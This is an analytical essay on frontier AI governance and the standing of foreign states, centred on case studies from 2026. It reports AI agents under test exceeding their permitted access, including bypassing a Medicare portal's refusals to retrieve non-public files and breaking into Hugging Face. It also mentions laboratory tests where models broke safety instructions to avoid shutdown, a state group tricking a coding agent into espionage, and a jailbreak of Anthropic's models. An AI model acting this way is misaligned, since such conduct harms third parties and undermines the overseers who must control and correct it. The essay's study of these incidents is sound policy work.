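# Who should have standing in the governance of cross-border risks from frontier AI

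## What is being governed, and what does it mean to have standing?

The governance of frontier AI consists of the laws, company policies and international arrangements that apply to the most capable artificial intelligence systems, covering how firms build them, who may use them, and what happens when they do damage. Most of these arrangements are national or internal to a company, but the systems work across borders. A model trained in California answers questions in Nairobi, and a program running on a server in one country can reach computers in almost any other. A decision made in one country can therefore greatly affect people and governments elsewhere. The question of standing is whether this gives them any claim on the people who decide, and if so, what they are entitled to.

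### The systems and the firms that build them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on it. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser.

The phrase "at a given time" causes difficulty for lawmakers because the frontier keeps moving. One response is to set a numerical threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a US export rule of January 2025 that set one at 10^26 computing operations used in training; the next administration rescinded the rule within months. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by what it can do, regardless of size or computing power. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial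 Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) gives a good reason to distrust thresholds. Many were set before "reasoning" models appeared and would have missed them, even though they were plainly at the frontier, because much of their ability comes from further training after the main run. Firms also alter their models almost weekly. Ball concludes that the law should apply to the company, which is more stable than any one model.

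The developer is the firm that trains a frontier AI system and controls its testing, release and withdrawal. The host state is the state whose law governs the developer because the firm has its seat or does its main work there.

Few countries and companies develop frontier AI. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), scientists from some forty countries put the US share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. They add that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 "notable" models for 2025, of which 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Industry produced 87 of the 95, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. The Indian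 Express article *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* gives the UN panel's higher count of 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 13 from everywhere else. The counts may differ only because they were made on different dates, since curators keep adding older models to the database behind the Stanford figures. On either count, the US and China produced more than four-fifths of the total.

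"Notable" is also a broader term than "frontier". The database includes models for their historical significance or citations as well as their performance, so a count of frontier systems alone would probably be even more lopsided. Newcomers will find it hard to compete because the cost of training leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, according to the figures Woodward and Rogoyski use.

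Some power lies outside the two host states. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Several Chinese firms publish the weights of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough hardware can run them without the developer's permission. The most striking recent case is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. In a joint British and American government test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Open weights therefore let more people use models that are some distance behind the best, but they have done much less to increase the number of people who can build such models.

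### The decisions that matter

A developer first decides to train a model, then decides how to test it and which safeguards to switch off during testing. It may use the model internally, on its own code and research, before anyone outside the company has heard of it. It can release the model to the public, or only to chosen organisations if general access seems too dangerous. It can withdraw the model later, but if it has published the weights, copies will stay in circulation. At every stage, the developer also decides what to disclose.

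According to the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, private firms make the most consequential of these choices: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Host states can intervene, as the United States did forcefully in June 2026, but they mostly act on a product that already exists. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been arguing internally over whether their strongest unreleased models are fit for release, and whether the firms should restrict them or even stop training more capable ones, according to the Axios reporting in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. The account relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, two companies are currently treating a question of worldwide interest as an internal matter.

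Outsiders need disclosure before they can do anything else. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training duration of several of their largest systems. Ball lists public information about a model's risks and government testing before deployment among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, so he argues that governance should give developers an incentive to do them. It also follows that everyone else depends on developers to do these tasks.

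### Five ways harm crosses a border

Cross-border harm is damage in one country that results from the development, use or withholding of an AI system controlled from another country. It can happen in at least five ways, which differ in whose decision led to the harm.

An agent may act outside its permitted scope. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in what it believed was an isolated environment had entered the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent's entry into another country's Medicare portal, discussed in the next section, is another example. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models did what their operators had asked, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had failed to enforce any boundary. This matters for standing because the cause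 would then be a decision about testing, made at a stage when the public had no model to object to.

A third party may misuse the system. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked the firm's coding agent into helping with an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In such a case, the intruder is the main wrongdoer, and the developer is responsible for what it released and how closely it monitored its use.

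Ordinary deployment of a system in a setting it was not built for can also cause harm. For example, someone might describe a symptom to a chatbot in a language it handles badly and receive fluent but mistaken advice. The conditions for this are common. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, and lists uneven performance across languages among these systems' remaining limits. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns developing countries that they must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. Such harm tends to be scattered and hard to detect, so discussions that focus on attacks and accidents can easily overlook it.

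The gravest possibility is a failure of control with worldwide effects, in which neither the developer nor anyone else can stop or correct a system. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests in which AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests are weak evidence of how likely such a failure is, and the World Internet Conference report says the conditions that could trigger one remain poorly understood. However, the United Nations panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The probability of such a failure is disputed, but there is little doubt that it would affect people around the world.

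Finally, people can be harmed when they are refused a model they need to defend themselves. In June 2026, after a US order required licences for any foreign user, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for everyone, and businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost them without warning. Defenders use such models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country falls steadily behind if its enemies have frontier tools and its own defenders do not. They call this exposure prospective, since basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions.

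Releasing a capable model more widely increases the risk of misuse because more attackers can rent it, but restricting its release denies access to more defenders. A hospital in a small country has a stake in preventing both problems. We should therefore not expect affected parties to agree with one another, or always to ask for more caution.

### Who is affected, and what they might claim

A person, group, organisation or state is an affected party if a decision about a frontier AI system harms its interests or puts them at risk. This includes parties that have not yet been harmed. Calling a party affected does not settle what anyone owes it. It takes a separate argument to establish the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

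Standing, in the wide sense that matters for governance, is a recognised claim to one or more of these:

- to be told: to receive information about a decision or an incident, in time to use it;
- to be heard: to put one's case to those who decide, while the case can still change their minds;
- to share in the decision: to hold a vote, a seat or a veto;
- to seek a remedy: to go to a court or other body that can order compensation or put a stop to the harm.

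These are grades in the sense that sharing in a decision is a stronger claim than hearing about it, but a party can hold one without the others. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, which could include publishing their evaluations and risks. In return, the developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay for wrongful harm) when a customer misuses a model. The victim of such misuse might then have more information than today but no damages claim against the developer. Conversely, a company that an escaped agent breaks into may be able to sue afterwards, even though nobody warned it that the test was taking place.

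Communities near AI data centres usually complain that they are consulted but have no share in the decision. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes residents who take part in consultations but rarely feel heard, because companies gather their information and keep the power. IHRB judges engagement by whether it changes outcomes. Taken literally, that test seems too strict, since a person can have a fair hearing and still lose the argument. A better test would be whether the hearing could have changed the outcome, and many consultations would fail that too.

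A state can also hold a seat without the knowledge to use it. Members of the United Nations vote on its AI resolutions, but according to the United Nations panel, most of them depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. They also cannot count on being told when something goes wrong. Of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference team assessed up to August 2026, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June had no notice, no contractual remedy and no part in the decision.

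Courts use the word "standing" more narrowly, to mean the right to bring a particular case. In US federal courts, for example, a claimant must show an injury of its own, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and a harm that a judgment could redress. Someone who faces a diffuse risk shared with everyone else on the planet will generally fail this test. The test may be a sensible way to ration judges' time, but it does not settle the political question of whether that person is owed a warning or a hearing.

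People also confuse having their interests considered with having power themselves. A conscientious developer may carefully weigh the danger to people in Kenya or Peru before it releases a model. Those people still have no standing if the developer can stop doing so next year and owes them no explanation. A small state with a vote may still lose every time, but consideration lasts only as long as the decider's goodwill, and it depends on the decider knowing what life is like where the harm would fall. IHRB makes a similar point when it asks companies to speak of "rights-holders" instead of "stakeholders". Chesterman finds the same confusion in academic writing. He is reviewing Matthijs Maas's 600-page study of global AI governance, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times, and Chesterman complains that the word hides the question of who has the power to act and what reason they have to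 use it.

### Who decides and who bears the risk

The people who decide about frontier AI systems and the people who bear the risk are largely different, though the two groups overlap. A worldwide failure of control would reach the developers' own families, which gives the firms a selfish reason for care. Citizens of a host state bear many of the same risks as foreigners but have at least some political influence over the government that regulates the firms. But about four in five people worldwide live in neither the United States nor China, and their governments have mostly been absent from the rule-making as well. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred or so had joined none. According to the analysis of African AI policy in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*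 (2026), other countries are building the rules for advanced AI without substantial African input, and those rules may come to govern African systems anyway. At the launch of the scientific panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that every further advance made before countries agree on common rules leaves governments and the public with less influence over the outcome (UN News, 2026).

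## What happened when an AI agent entered another country's government systems?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered an Australian government website without permission. It took little of value, and the government has called the effects minor. But a government review, a parliamentary inquiry and almost 100 pages of tabled emails and text messages now let outsiders trace who knew what on which day. The case is therefore a good test of what a state can claim when someone else's AI system enters its computers.

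### From the test to the Prime Minister's office

The agent ran on an experimental OpenAI model used for internal training and evaluation, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site where researchers look up aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the refusals and retrieved non-public files.

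The agent entered between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline from the tabled documents. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, Anthony Albanese gives the date as 18 June, which is also correct because it was still late morning on 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its head office. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* mistakenly gives the date as 18 July, and therefore counts nearly eight weeks until OpenAI gave notice. The real gap was just under twelve weeks.

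No Australian agency noticed the intrusion, and at first neither did OpenAI. In July the company learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and began searching the records of billions of past test and training runs. Its security staff had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another four weeks. In early September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that Altman had not known, although others in the company had.

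At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute first heard about it nine days after the email. Officials had no clear picture of what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Albanese told the public two days later.

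About 92 days therefore passed between the intrusion and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 days OpenAI had not found the incident, and for at least 29 more it had found it but not told the victim. The last nine days passed within the Australian government. Albanese's complaint that the company took "way too long" is fair on these figures, though the choice of a public mailbox probably also explains some of the delay in Canberra. The delay also left the weakness in place for others to find as late as mid-September.

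### What the agent reached

The agent accessed both public and non-public files on the portal, and Services Australia said the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the material consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Albanese said on 24 September that the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, and that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Marles said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. The government has closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

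Both parties had reasons to reassure people, and outsiders cannot fully check their accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Albanese's government published its review's recommendations but not its findings. Still, nothing that has emerged since, including the tabled emails, contradicts the official account of what the agent took.

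Reports also differ on the number of websites. In September Albanese said that the agent might have interacted with three sites besides the Medicare portal, belonging to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, a Reuters report of 6 October in The Straits Times, gives the same total of four. On the same day, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) put the total at five or more federal and state sites. OpenAI was still searching its records, so the higher figure may be the more recent one.

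The government has described a break-in only at the Medicare portal. Marles said that the agent's dealings with the three other sites appeared to be "entirely normal" and had yielded only public information. But "entirely normal" seems too generous for the Institute of Health and Welfare, if the agent did try to get non-public data there before it gave up.

### The hearing of 6 October

Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before anyone in Canberra knew about the intrusion. Albanese referred the incident to the committee, which questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, and Kwon flew in to apologise in his place. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) suggests that sending someone so senior showed the company took the matter seriously, but also spared it the attention Altman would have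 drawn.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He said it had since learned that it is better to tell people early with partial information. The reason for waiting has some merit, since a company that sends out half-understood warnings will raise some false alarms, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had used those four weeks to find the right person to tell. Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

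He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to the committee that they could currently choose whether to notify the authorities, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard as it went along, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions.

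### What Australia has proposed

Albanese ordered a rapid review on the day he disclosed the incident. His own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), led it. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required officials to examine whether AI firms should have to notify the government of incidents, whether existing offences and penalties were adequate, and how agencies shared information. Services Australia took part in the review, although its own handling of the email also needed examining.

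Without waiting for the review, the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, recommending that the government place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that the committee's proposals would require developers deploying frontier models or agents in the country to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

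On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, which some press accounts overstated. The third is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. Another is that officials examine a possible "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by their models. Others concern the government's own defences, such as having fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet.

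The firmer promise came in a policy announcement on the same day. Under the proposed Australian AI Standards, frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have six obligations, which UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists from the Guardian:

- to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and deployment;
- to identify and manage serious risks;
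- to notify the government promptly of incidents;
- to allow independent assessment of their models;
- to publish their safety frameworks;
- to respond when the standards change.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce them and could impose significant penalties.

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, then made 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, says that the committee wants the evaluators inside each lab to have "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. That is hard to arrange for a company whose laboratories are in California. The committee suggests that firms that train their models abroad comply through AI Safety Institutes (government bodies in several countries that test advanced models) and related organisations.

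Under the arrangement, an American or British institute would presumably investigate and share its findings. A middle-sized country could then avoid duplicating expensive work and would not need to send inspectors to places where it has no authority. But Australia would depend on how much access the foreign institute has and how much it is willing to share. The early-access condition is more direct, but it covers only models that companies train in Australia, so it probably would not have covered the June test.

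Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that tests should cover the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks. The Medicare case supports her argument, because an evaluator who had checked only whether the agent returned the spending figures would have missed the problem.

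None of these measures was law at the start of December 2026. The government had aimed to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but by 10 November it expected to do so in early 2027, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* describes the regulator, the changes to criminal law and the mandatory protections as plans for 2027. OpenAI's new practice of immediate notification is already in effect, but only as company policy.

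### Other intrusions by agents under test

Marles said the Medicare incident was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems. In the spring of the same year, agents from OpenAI had already taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026).

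The Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July was much larger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security test had taken part. The attack also came to light differently. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to spot an intruder, whereas the statistics portal was an old system that few people were watching.

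Anthropic has had similar problems. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. At the Sydney hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched its records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and that it would have notified the government of any breach within days. But the company can only report a breach after discovering it, which can take months, as the April tests show.

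OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents took actions that nobody intended. Some of these incidents may not have been break-ins. The total may rise because the company is reviewing tests back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

Developers search for such intrusions voluntarily, and they have an incentive not to. A developer that searches thoroughly finds incidents and has to apologise for them before a foreign parliament, while one that does not search can truthfully say it knows of none. The list of known intrusions in 2026 therefore depends on how alert the victims were and how thoroughly each developer searched, which makes it poor evidence of which developer's agents are safest.

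### How much standing did Australia have?

Of the four grades of standing, Australia did best on being heard. It had almost no share in the decision and almost no remedy.

Services Australia had no recognised claim to be told of the harm. It found out because the developer searched its own logs and chose to report it by email. No Australian rule required the email, and the United States has no system that generally obliges companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they find it. Whether the American government owed Australia a warning is a separate question of international law. The email also came too late to be of much use. Had it been sent in mid-August, the agency could have repaired the weakness a month earlier.

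The proposed reporting duty would address the 29 days or more during which OpenAI knew about the incident and did not report it. It would do much less about the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report something it has not found. The committee's recommendation of active risk monitoring might close some of that gap if it came to mean that developers must keep records of their agents' actions and search them promptly.

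Australia got a real hearing after the event. Albanese complained directly to Altman, and a senior executive answered questions in public. OpenAI changed its notification practice, so the hearing was able to affect the outcome. But the hearing concerned how the company behaves after an intrusion. Nobody had asked Australia beforehand whether an agent without the usual safeguards should be doing research on its government's websites.

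Australia also had no share in that decision. The proposed evaluators would bring it closer to having one in future cases, because they could see a risky test while it was being planned. But as the committee describes them, they would assess and report, so Australia would be better informed without gaining a vote or a veto.

The only remedy so far has been the apology. In September Albanese said his government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. By November the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article states that the agent broke no current law. That may be right, but no court has considered the question, and none is likely to without an investigation. This would also be a weak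 case for testing what OpenAI might owe in damages, because there was so little measurable loss.

The committee's report recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using information it was required to hand over about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. The argument is that firms will report more fully if their reports cannot be used against them, and full reports are very important when victims cannot detect intrusions themselves. But in a case like Medicare, the developer's report may be the only evidence, and an independent investigation would have to reconstruct from the victim's side something the victim never noticed. The protection seems reasonable for accidents with minor effects, but for serious harm it would need an exception, or at least another route to compensation.

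### What a smaller country could have obtained

Australia, a rich ally of the United States, had several advantages in dealing with OpenAI. Its Prime Minister could raise the matter with Altman by phone in late September, when both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Its signals intelligence agency could help with the forensic work. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be contrite, because both were waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres where they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power.

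A small or poor country in the same position would probably still have received the email. OpenAI sent it before Australia had applied any pressure, and has written to more than 100 organisations. It is less certain that the country could have acted on it. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, yet it took a day and a half to see the email and five days to confirm the problem. An agency with two technicians and a mailbox nobody monitors might have taken months. Most of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

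Beyond the email, such a country would have had little to bargain with. It could have invited OpenAI's executives to testify, but they would have had much less reason to come. A national law on incident reporting would also have less effect if the developer had no office, data centre or important customers there.

Altman stayed away from the hearing despite Australia's market weight, and the government's wish for investment may have softened its response. The rapid review that considered new criminal penalties for AI companies also urged the government to encourage those companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. A country with no prospect of attracting a data centre does not risk losing that kind of investment by complaining.

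Smaller countries may also gain from Australia's pressure on OpenAI. The company's promise to notify affected parties immediately was not limited to Australians, so a health ministry in Fiji or Malawi should now find out sooner if an agent enters its systems. But OpenAI could withdraw the promise at any time, and neither ministry could hold the company to it.

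## Who decides which countries may use a restricted frontier model?

The Medicare case arose from something an AI agent did, but a country can also be affected by a model it may not use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, only to selected organisations. This is known as a restricted release. For two months the firm mostly chose the users itself, although the US government objected to some of its choices. In June the government took over the decision by forbidding foreigners to use Anthropic's two newest models without a licence.

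### How being refused a model can do harm

Defenders want such a model so they can repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

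The overview page of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes early access as a head start for defenders, which implies that defenders without it start late. They still benefit when somebody with the model finds a flaw in Linux, because once the maintainers fix it, Linux users everywhere can install the fix. But this doesn't help with software that only one organisation runs, such as a bank's own payment system or a tax authority's database. Places with few technicians are also slow to install fixes, and attackers can learn from a published fix what to look for on machines that nobody has updated.

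Whether a refusal counts as harm depends on what we compare it with. A Portuguese bank that did not get Mythos in April was no worse protected than it had been in March, but it becomes worse off if attackers get a comparable model before it has had time to prepare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other firms to have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A refusal that lasts a few weeks probably does little harm, but one that lasts until attackers catch up could do serious harm. Withdrawing a model from people who already rely on it is more clearly a harm, because they lose something they had.

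### Who got Mythos first

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

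PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* cites an Agence France-Presse report that found no non-American organisation among the roughly 40 companies first offered the model. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it early, but as an evaluator.

Foreign financial authorities reacted within days. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned on 14 April that Mythos could do great damage in the wrong hands. The next day Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said he wanted to raise the model with his counterparts, and G7 finance chiefs discussed the need for an international framework, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. At this point foreign officials were mainly asking for information. They feared that American banks would be told more than their own banks. They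 had some reason to, because the US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman had called in the largest American banks to discuss Mythos.

Requests for the model itself soon followed. On 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said British financial institutions would get it within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Six weeks later the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said British banks had still not worked out access. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes his argument that a purely national approach cannot work, because banks are so interconnected that damage from an attack spills across borders. If he is right, American banks are also safer when foreign banks can use the model to check their own systems, so the host state has a selfish reason to allow it.

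The White House was partly responsible for the delay. Anthropic had wanted to add about 70 organisations in the spring, bringing the total to roughly 120, but the White House objected over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In a statement reported in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that capacity was a problem and said it was discussing further participants with the government.

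On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to Claude Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that the company declined to name the new organisations. The Financial Times obtained a list of countries from an unnamed source, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces. Eight of the countries are European, including France, Germany and Sweden, and the other six are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only country on it that is not rich.

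### Did the European Commission need American permission?

By 11 May, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the company's most advanced cyber AI model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, contrasts this with OpenAI, which had just offered EU authorities and businesses its own restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

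In May, CNBC and Bloomberg each reported a version of the claim that the Commission would need the US government's permission to access Anthropic's Mythos model. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos* relays, in Bulgarian, that CNBC's sources said Anthropic had told Brussels it needed Washington's permission, and that the administration opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general. Quartz (2026) also attributes to CNBC the claim that Anthropic regarded American clearance as a precondition. Bloomberg's version, printed in Miami Herald as *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, was more cautious, citing one person who said that a final decision "would likely require" American approval.

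The report is therefore probably right in substance, though all the sources for it are anonymous. In these accounts, Anthropic needed the permission. No one is reported to have ordered the Commission to apply for it, although the Commission did step up its own talks with the administration.

There was no obvious legal basis for such a requirement in May. An executive order of 2 June then ruled out mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The most likely explanation for Anthropic's compliance is that it was already in a legal battle with the Pentagon and did not want to defy the White House on a second matter. An informal veto like this is very hard for outsiders to contest because there is no published decision to object to.

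Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that it would give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. ENISA had not yet received it when the US government intervened.

### The export control directive of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

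The order did not apply to Americans. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the technique narrow and objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order deprived defenders of a tool but did little to hinder attackers. Nearly 80 security executives and experts made the same complaint in an open letter, described in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

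Officials saw the danger differently. One told Politico that they had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate before using export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision was based on the department's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. The department has not published enough for outsiders to judge that evaluation.

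The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three earlier opinions, it had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code, is not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but covered every foreigner in the world, a reach for which the law firm found no precedent.

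Allies got no exemption. Downing Street lobbied for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces the phrase to a single unnamed source in the Telegraph, so American officials may not have told the British this. Still, there is no sign that Britain got special treatment.

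Politicians in Europe began to speak of an American "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology can be unplugged overnight. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting the model. The model was only three days old, so a pilot cannot have gone far, and the practical losses were probably small. The more serious worry was dependence, since the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from non-EU countries, according to Fortune (2026).

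A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took the less alarmed view that this was probably a security problem badly in need of clear rules, not an attempt to pressure Europe by cutting off access. The order's worldwide scope supports that reading. But a hospital that loses a tool is in the same position whether or not anyone meant to pressure its government.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, all American. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick's letter left open the possibility of reimposing the controls if circumstances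 changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both affected. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request and gave officials the names of the participants.

### Can a private firm choose among states?

In April and May, Anthropic helped decide which governments and banks could use the best available tool to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Voters had not chosen the firm for this task, and an excluded country had nowhere to appeal. The legitimacy objection is that no private firm is entitled to choose among states in this way, even if it chooses well.

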